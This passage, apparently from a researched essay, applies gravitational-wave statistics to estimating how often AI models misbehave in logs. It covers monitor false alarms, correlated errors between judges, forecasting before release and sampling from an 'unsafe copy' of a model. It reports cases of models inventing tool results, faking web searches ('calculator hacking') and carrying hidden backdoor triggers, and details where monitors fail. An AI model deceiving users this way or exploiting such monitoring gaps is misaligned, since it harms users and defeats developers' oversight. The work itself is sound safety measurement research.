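In the HIV example, the last term in the brackets accounts for about 80% of the variance, because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people. When a behaviour is rare, errors in recall contribute very little to the variance because they are multiplied by π², but no similarly small factor reduces the contribution from the error in f.

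The invented store from the first section has 10 harmful transcripts among 100 million, and its monitor raises about 1,009 alarms. Suppose the developer measured the false-positive rate on 10 million harmless transcripts. It would expect about 100 false alarms, but that count varies by about 10 from chance alone, so the measured rate could easily be 10% too high or too low. The table shows the resulting corrected estimates.

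| Measured false-positive rate | False alarms it implies | Corrected number of harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 in 100,000 | 900 | 121 |
| 0.99 in 100,000 | 990 | 21 |
| 1.00 in 100,000 (the true rate) | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1.01 in 100,000 | 1,010 | −1 |
| 1.10 in 100,000 | 1,100 | −101 |

To measure the false-alarm rate to within about 1%, the developer would need a billion harmless transcripts, ten times as many as the store contains. Even if the developer knew this rate exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms in the store would leave an uncertainty of about 35 harmful transcripts. By contrast, mistaking a recall of 0.9 for 0.8 would change the estimate only from 10 harmful transcripts to 11.

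False positives can distort the estimate even when the behaviour is much more common than this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. If that share is 0.1% and the language model that labels the content has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of its positives are false. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but corrects it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the invented store, the false-positive rate is 99% of the measured prevalence.

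One remedy is to raise the prevalence with a first filter before applying the correction. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, applies the correction only to reports that have passed such a filter, 78% of which are true cases. The correction is stable at that prevalence, but it cannot recover cases that the filter discarded. Anthropic's search for break-ins also had a first filter, but 9.2 million transcripts passed it and only seven harmful runs are known, so the prevalence was still far too low for a stable correction.

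The estimator also fails if recall is barely higher than the false-positive rate, because the denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. It adds that a developer can reuse r and f for a new model only if the grading model makes errors at the same rates on the new model's answers.

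### Labelling flagged and unflagged transcripts

A developer can avoid estimating f at all if people read every alarm. In the invented store, they would read 1,009 transcripts and find nine true events. That leaves the misses, which they can estimate by reading a random sample of the transcripts that raised no alarm:

harmful transcripts ≈ true alarms + unflagged transcripts × share of the unflagged sample that is harmful

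Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used random sampling to check a search of real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. The team had a language model look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 20,000 conversations, and it flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, so clinicians read the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80 and found three in which the chatbot had offered no crisis resources.

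To learn what the search might have missed, clinicians then read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without knowing which ones the language model had flagged. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The language model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Six out of six is compatible with any recall from 54% to 100%, so Stamatis and colleagues estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and about 5.5 failures.

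That range assumes the language model detects the chatbot's failures as reliably as it detects other conversations about self-harm. The six conversations can't confirm this, because the chatbot responded properly in all of them. Ambiguous wording might mislead both the chatbot and the language model that checks it. The random sample gives a limit that does not depend on the language model. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.5%, which would allow up to 100 failures in the 20,000.

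Human reviewers miss things too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model scanners built to find faults such as broken tools and leaked answers. For planning, the researchers assumed that people would catch 80% of these faults. In the final test, their reviewers could see the scanners' output. A reviewer who sees that a scanner found nothing may read less carefully, which would make the scanner's recall look better than it is. Blind review, as in the study of Ash, avoids this problem.

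Random sampling works poorly when the missed events are very rare. In the invented store, the monitor missed one event among almost 100 million unflagged transcripts. To show that it had missed no more than ten, people would have to read 30 million of those transcripts and find no events.

Pinterest makes better use of its labels by sampling suspicious items more often. An item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from another model, and is never zero. Dobi and colleagues weight each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. Over a year of daily use, samples drawn with the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone.

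A developer could do the same with transcripts. Suppose people label 10,000 of the million most suspicious transcripts in a store of 100 million, and 10,000 of the other 99 million. Each harmful transcript in the first sample represents 100, and each one in the second represents 9,900. If they find five in the first sample and one in the second, the estimate is 500 + 9,900 = 10,400. Without the one harmful transcript in the second sample, the estimate would have been 500.

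Relying too heavily on the risk score makes such jumps worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score cut the width of the confidence interval by 46%. When they used the fourth power of the score instead, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself.

### Upper limits from empty searches

If a search finds no true events, the developer can still calculate an upper limit on the rate. A search of N transcripts with prevalence π and recall r finds an average of Nπr true events. By the argument behind the rule of three, the chance of finding none falls to 5% when that average is about 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore

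π ≈ 3 / (N × recall)

The table applies this to a scan of 10 million transcripts. The last row uses the recall calculated in the previous section for a monitor that reads 0.2% of the traffic.

| Recall | Upper limit on the rate | Events this would allow in the next billion transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.0013 | 1 in 4,300 | 230,000 |

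These limits describe the underlying rate, not the number of events in the transcripts already scanned. With a recall of 1.0, an empty scan means that those 10 million transcripts contain no events, though the next 10 million might. With a recall of 0.3, the scanned transcripts could contain as many as eight events, because a scan would miss all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸).

Mohl and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide how many transcripts to check. To rule out a fault in 5% or more of a benchmark's runs, they need about 75 clean transcripts if people check them with 80% recall, or about 120 if a scanner checks them with 50% recall.

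An empty search puts no upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs unless the search's recall is known. Anthropic's search of its contractor platforms, for example, turned up no clear misuse, but Anthropic has not published the recall. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one test batch. If the check had perfect recall, that result would have put the share of faulty conversations below about 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

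The check had missed all 23, so its measured recall was zero and the formula sets no limit. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help either, because if nothing raises an alarm and the false-positive rate is zero, it gives a prevalence of zero whatever the recall.

The language model inside the check had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 conversations in a set of 220. But the notes had no effect, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule.

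### Forecasting rates before release

Logs show how often a model misbehaved after its release, but a developer would like to know before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a forecasting method that OpenAI published in July 2026. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast.

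The team tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release and revised them on April 20, after improving the simulation. The model had been public for weeks by then, but the team did not look at the real rates until the next day.

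Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the rates differ so much between categories. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, they ranged from 2 to 322 cases per 100,000 replies, so forecasts can be several times too high or too low and still put the categories in roughly the right order. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, and reusing the previous model's rates gives about 0.87.

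The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than those previous rates, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its worst errors were large. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
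| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and it predicted a decrease when the behaviour became more common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own traffic, the simulation still gave the wrong rates for the categories with these errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

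The simulation was more useful when rates changed. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where OpenAI also had a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for that test.

The same grader produced the forecasts and the measured rates, so agreement between them does not show that either is correct. If the grader wrongly flagged 4 in 100,000 harmless replies, both figures would be about 4 per 100,000 too high. That error would hardly matter for a behaviour with a rate of 300, but it could account for most of the 4.6 that the team measured for extremist content.

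### The search for new kinds of misbehaviour

The team also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour outside its 20 categories would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. To test this, the team ran an automated audit on about 700,000 conversations from the two weeks after March 12.

The exact threshold, 0.00286%, rests on three assumptions: the audit is certain to find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, there are at most ten new kinds, and the team accepts a 5% chance of missing any of them. A Bonferroni correction divides that 5% equally among the ten kinds, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower,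 but it would require the audit to recognise a new behaviour from a single example.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the prediction. The strength of this evidence depends on the first assumption, which has little support. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but they tested this in hindsight, and calculator hacking is just one fairly common behaviour. If the audit needed 100 examples instead of ten, the threshold would rise to nearly 0.02%.

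Even 0.00286% is high for severe harm, since it would allow 28,600 cases in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The claim also doesn't cover business customers, coding agents or conversations with attached files, which the team excluded from its data.

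### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Importance sampling can estimate lower probabilities by making the rare event common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt nearly every time may occasionally give a harmful answer. Of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when the team took its single most predictable answer to each, and complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

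To avoid drawing so many samples, the team makes an unsafe copy of the model. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference back in while the copy writes. The copy gives harmful answers much more often. For each answer x, they calculate the probability p(x) that the original model would have written it and the probability q(x) that the copy would. With k answers from the copy, the estimate is

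probability of harm ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in 10. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful. If each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original, each counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer. Together they count as 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

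In tests on five small models, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The team could check it against only 10,000 direct samples per prompt, so its estimates far below 1 in 10,000 remain untested. For one request, it estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer, but a reworded version of the request had a chance of 1.5 in 1,000. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to other wordings.

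The method also needs access to the model's weights and depends on the judge. Its estimate can be badly wrong when the copy rarely gives some of the harmful answers that the original can give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) sets out to fix this weakness. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers, or 1 in 20,000 of all its answers, are of a kind that the copy gives only once in a million. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will almost certainly contain none of these, and the estimate will be half the true value. If one turns up, it will have a weight of 50 and push the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. This is the same problem as the single heavily weighted transcript in the invented store.

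Other researchers do not use an unsafe copy of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses the original model and devotes more of the samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly rewrite an answer from some point onwards and favour versions closer to the event. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with unusually hard-to-read text as the rare event, so their results are not yet evidence about harmful behaviour.

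All of these methods estimate the chance of harm for given prompts. To estimate how often harm occurs in real use, a developer also needs a representative sample of users' prompts.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test with 1,000 prompts shows how risky the worst prompt in 1,000 is, but after release the worst in a billion may matter more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. They first estimated the probability p that each prompt would produce the harmful behaviour.

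The method assumes that the upper tail of these risks follows the Gumbel form, one of three shapes that the extremes of many distributions approach. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each was. Extending the line estimates the highest risk to expect from any prompt in a larger set.

In practice, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion, of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. Since −log p has halved, the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for 10,000 prompts and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for 100,000. A small error in the slope, which depends on only ten prompts, would change these forecasts a great deal.

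Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, including those that started from only 100 prompts, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest.

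In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to get better values of p. The tests also covered an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, with new prompts from the same source as the old ones. If users change what they ask after a release, or the tail departs from the fitted line beyond the prompts tested, the extrapolation will be wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that this kind of extrapolation fits them better.

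## Whether AI logs allow an equivalent of time shifts

Time shifts work because the two LIGO detectors are 3,000 km apart and mostly have separate noise. A developer could similarly flag a transcript only if two monitors both flag it, and estimate the accidental agreements by pairing one monitor's score on each transcript with the other's score on a different transcript. But both monitors score the same text, so if one mistakes a harmless hacking exercise for a break-in, the other probably will too.

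### Pairing scores from different transcripts

If two monitors each have a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, each will raise about 100,000 false alarms in 100 million harmless transcripts. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same transcript about one time in a million, producing about 100 joint false alarms. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms coincided with the other's, there would be about 10,000.

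The developer now pairs the first monitor's score on each transcript with the second monitor's score on the next one in the list. Two unrelated transcripts have no misleading text in common, so about 100 of these pairs pass both thresholds. More shifts would make this figure very precise, but it would still be a hundred times too low.

The developer would find many more joint alarms in the real data than in the shifted data. In a gravitational-wave search, such an excess is evidence of real signals, but in AI logs it shows only that something in the text sets off both monitors. A harmless exercise can do that just as a real break-in can.

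Let f be the false-positive rate of each monitor and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The rate of joint false alarms is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

Shifted pairs measure only f². For a small f, the true rate is higher by a factor of about 1 + ρ/f, so the same correlation causes a larger underestimate, relative to the true rate, when the monitors are more selective. The table shows this for 100 million transcripts.

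| False-positive rate of each monitor | Joint false alarms if errors are independent | Joint false alarms if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 109,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,090 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

Time shifts also fail to account for false alarms from disturbances that reach both LIGO sites, but such disturbances are rare, and other sensors can detect them. When two monitors read the same transcript, however, the transcript is always a shared source of error.

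The developer could pair only similar transcripts, such as one hacking exercise with another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran a similar test. Nine language models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06, so matching by difficulty reproduced only about 15% of the original correlation.

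Giving up the pairing also means losing the extra background that time shifts provide. LIGO used them to get 608,000 years of background from 16 days of data, but without pairing, a million harmless transcripts provide only a million background examples.

A better second detector would use a record other than the transcript's text, such as a log of outgoing network connections. A crime story can mislead a monitor that reads the transcript, but it won't open any connections. Pairing network alerts with transcripts they don't belong to would then give a more realistic count of accidental matches. The count would still be too low, because an agent that downloads software for a good reason can set off both alarms.

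### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

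These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, not how often they were wrong on the same question. For monitors that answer only yes or no, what matters is how often they are wrong on the same transcript, because two wrong verdicts on one transcript are always identical.

Later studies measured the correlation ρ directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 on 1,133 pairs of answers. For n judges, a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

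n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, Kohli's nine were equivalent to 2.2. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. These had an average correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to 2.6 independent combinations.

Better models did not have more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With that correlation, the formula for joint errors gives a similar factor, 7.4, for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the factor would be about 560 if the correlation stayed the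 same.

Choosing models from different companies may help only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But Kohli found the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower average correlation, 0.07, when they paired a leading model with a small open-weight one. Even at that correlation, the invented store would have about 7,100 joint false alarms. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge.

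An average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the trusted labels so that one group of judges would be wrong together more often. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, majority decisions became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The formula therefore made the panel seem equivalent to 6.0 independent judges, up from 3.4.

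Most of these judges were wrong far too often to serve as monitors. The closest evidence on rare false alarms comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026). Karne tested seven monitors on 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Four used the text and three used the protected model's activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the messages.

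Two such monitors would together flag 2% of messages if they never flagged the same one, and 1.99% if their errors were independent. The 21 possible pairs actually flagged between 1.5% and 1.9%, so both monitors in a pair flagged roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the messages. That is 10 to 50 messages in every 10,000, whereas independent errors would give one. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded. They imply that between a tenth and a half of each monitor's false alarms coincided with the other's. The invented example used one tenth, which is at the favourable end of this range.

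However, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested how well five language models could find signs of an attack in security logs and found that they shared few false positives. In one set of 37 distinct false positives, two models shared one and no three models shared any. The paper suggests that combining different models could therefore lower the false-positive rate. That is plausible, but even a small overlap can be far above chance. If the two invented monitors shared only one in 37 of their false alarms, they would have 2,700 joint false alarms instead of the 100 expected by chance.

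A developer can measure the overlap without shifting anything by running the second monitor on a sample of the first monitor's alarms. When true events are very rare, nearly all of these alarms are false. In the invented store, the second monitor would flag about 100 of 1,000 such alarms, compared with one if the two monitors' false alarms were independent. Multiplying that 10% by the first monitor's false-positive rate gives the correct joint rate of 1 in 10,000.

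### Pools of harmless chats

The most obvious substitute for a time-shifted background is a large collection of harmless conversations. The developer runs both monitors on these conversations and counts the joint alarms. Both monitors process the same text, as they would in the real search, so the count includes their shared errors.

The count is valid for the real search only if the pool resembles the real traffic. Karne checked this with a second pool, filtered in the same way from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS messages. A developer who expected a million false alarms from 100 million LMSYS-like chats would therefore get 2.0 to 3.6 million. The WildChat pool was 46% English and the LMSYS pool 79%, and more than a quarter of the LMSYS messages contained markers that replaced personal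 details. Karne did not test which differences mattered.

Setting the thresholds on the harder pool also makes the monitors miss more harmful requests. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. In one test with 344 harmful requests, one monitor, Qwen3Guard, missed 245 with the original threshold and 330 with the stricter one.

Cleaning a pool can also make it too easy to screen. Karne left out conversations already marked as toxic and messages longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A harmless pool has to exclude harmful conversations, but a toxicity filter also removes harmless ones that look harmful, which are the main source of false alarms.

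The pool can become outdated even if users don't change, because a monitor that reads a model's activations may behave differently after an update to that model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a check that scores the same harmless examples before and after the update, and treats the monitor as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or halves. If the monitor raises no false alarms on n examples, the check sets the rate to 1/n. With 10,000 examples, it would usually miss an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, because zero alarms and one alarm both count as 1 in 10,000.

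### Logs in which the event was impossible

A developer can run an AI agent on a computer disconnected from the internet. The agent can't break into another company's systems, so any alarm for such a break-in must be false. The logs come from the developer's own models doing realistic work, and they are the closest thing to a recording of pure noise, which gravitational-wave researchers can't make because nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves.

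Anthropic's hacking exercises, in which the prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, show how the method can fail. Anthropic writes that neither it nor the company that built the exercises knew about the open connection until extra monitoring revealed it in July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the first search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were affected.

Suppose a developer had used 141,006 such runs as its harmless background. A later break-in that scored above every harmless run, but below those six, would get a p-value of 7/141,007, or about 1 in 20,000, instead of 1 in 141,000. The developer might also have adjusted the monitor to stop flagging the six runs, which would have made it ignore real break-ins. To prevent this, the developer has to verify the disconnection without relying on the prompt. Anthropic mentions checking every route to the internet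 before the exercises begin and monitoring the logs in real time.

Even a properly disconnected run differs from a connected one. It contains no successful downloads or visits to real websites, so a monitor cannot mistake these for a break-in. The model may also act differently. Anthropic writes that Claude might have behaved differently towards real systems if the prompt had told it that it had internet access. Disconnection also rules out only certain events, since a model can still lie to a user without internet access.

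### Human labels on sampled alarms

People can read a random sample of the real search's alarms and count how many are false. This avoids the main problem with pools, because the alarms come from the traffic the developer cares about, with its own mixture of suspicious-looking material.

Reviewing the alarms measures the background much better than it measures the true events. Suppose the invented store also contains nine true events that both monitors flag, in addition to their 10,000 joint false alarms. A random sample of 300 alarms would probably contain none of the nine. The developer could then conclude, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of the alarms were true, but not whether there were nine true events or none. If reviewers read all the alarms and wrongly confirmed one harmless transcript in 100, they would confirm about 100 harmless transcripts along with the nine true events.

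A sample for measuring the overlap between monitors' false alarms has to come from the alarms themselves. Hossain and colleagues tested methods that adjust a panel's decisions for its judges' shared errors, and these methods need about 100 trusted labels. That can be enough when judges are often wrong, but a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise an average of 0.1 false alarms on 100 harmless transcripts, too few to show any overlap.

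Human reviewers read the same misleading text as the monitors, so their errors are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the nine language models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable because it draws from the pooled labels for each item instead of tracking individuals.

The labels also depend on how reviewers understand the question. In Karne's study, two people independently judged whether each of 300 answers complied with a harmful request. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.95, but their agreement with the language model that did the same job was about 0.6. Most of the disagreements were over answers that the model labeled evasive and the people labeled compliant.

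### Injected test transcripts

Pools, disconnected runs and sampled alarms all measure false alarms. To measure recall, developers need injected transcripts that contain a known harmful act.

Mohl and colleagues made such transcripts for their scanners by instructing an agent to misbehave on an ordinary benchmark task. They put the instruction in the system message, which sets up the agent before the task begins. They removed that message before the scanner read the transcript, because the scanner could otherwise have detected the instruction instead of the behaviour. They changed the tasks as little as possible. For each benchmark, they made up to three variants of each violation, which differed, for example, in how strongly they encouraged the agent to use leaked information.

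An agent that follows such an instruction may still write differently from one that misbehaves on its own. The larger danger is that developers plant only what their monitor already recognises. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, reports an unusually clear case. The system's scanner, which removes passwords and similar secrets from the records, found all 14 that the developers had planted. But they had shaped these secrets to match the scanner's rules, so the result shows that the rules work but not that they cover the secrets a real agent would encounter. The scanner also wrongly removed three of nine harmless decoys. After a repair it removed none, but the same developers had written both the decoys and the repair.

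If a developer requires two monitors to agree, it should run the injected transcripts through both. Two monitors with 90% recall each could have a joint recall between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of their misses coincide. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs missed the same harmful requests more often than expected if their misses were independent, though the excess was often small. One pair missed the same 163 of the 344 requests, compared with an expected 149.

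### Ranks and human readers

PyCBC's time-shift calculation and the conformal p-value rest on the same argument about ranks, which does not require a theory of the noise. This is the strongest statistical reason to apply gravitational-wave methods to AI logs.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies this argument to a monitor for hidden behaviours, such as a model ignoring its safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The monitor compares the model's activations with t directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest values so far and flags any new text whose value falls outside that range. If all n texts so far, including the newest, are harmless and of the same kind, the newest is equally likely to have any rank, so it sets a new high or low with a probability of at most 2/n. With t directions, the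 false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n.

This is a Bonferroni bound on ranks, and it needs a lot of data. Zhong and Raghunathan used 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate below 1% would then take 256,000 harmless texts, and guaranteeing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 256 million. The true rate can be much lower than the bound because many directions may respond to the same text.

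The strongest practical argument is that people can read the candidates. A weak gravitational-wave candidate is a short wiggle in noisy data, and studying it longer will not settle whether it came from a black hole merger. A transcript may show which machine an agent entered, what it took and whether the user had asked for it. The developer can then contact the machine's owner or check the network's records. A monitor can therefore be useful even with a false-alarm rate far too high for a gravitational-wave detection. Even with correlated errors, requiring both monitors to agree cuts the number of alarms in the invented store from 100,000 to 10,000. At ten minutes each, one person could read these in less than a year.

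### Changing traffic and repeated runs

The rank argument assumes that new harmless transcripts are like those in the calibration set, but AI traffic changes with every new model, tool and group of users. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time often violate this assumption because their order carries information. Their software includes conformal martingales, which are running tests that can detect when a stream of p-values departs from its expected pattern. Such a test can show a developer that its calibration is out of date, but it would probably detect a change in ordinary transcripts long before a change in the rare ones that cause false alarms.

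Using only recent data would help, but it would leave a developer with much less background than an astronomer. PyCBC Live turns five hours of data into about a century of background, while a developer gets only the harmless transcripts from those five hours. The suspected model also writes much of the text that a monitor reads, and that text can mislead the monitor.

Repeated runs cause a different problem. The six affected runs in Anthropic's first search came from only three incidents, and harmless runs repeat in the same way. Running one misleading exercise 1,000 times could produce 1,000 joint false alarms, but a calibration pool that contains the exercise once would predict at most one. PyCBC keeps at most one candidate per 10-second window, and a developer could similarly keep only the highest-scoring run of each task. The developer would have to do the same in the calibration pool,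 with the same number of runs per task, because the highest of 1,000 harmless scores is usually much higher than a single score. The developer would also have to recognise near-copies of a task that appear under different names.
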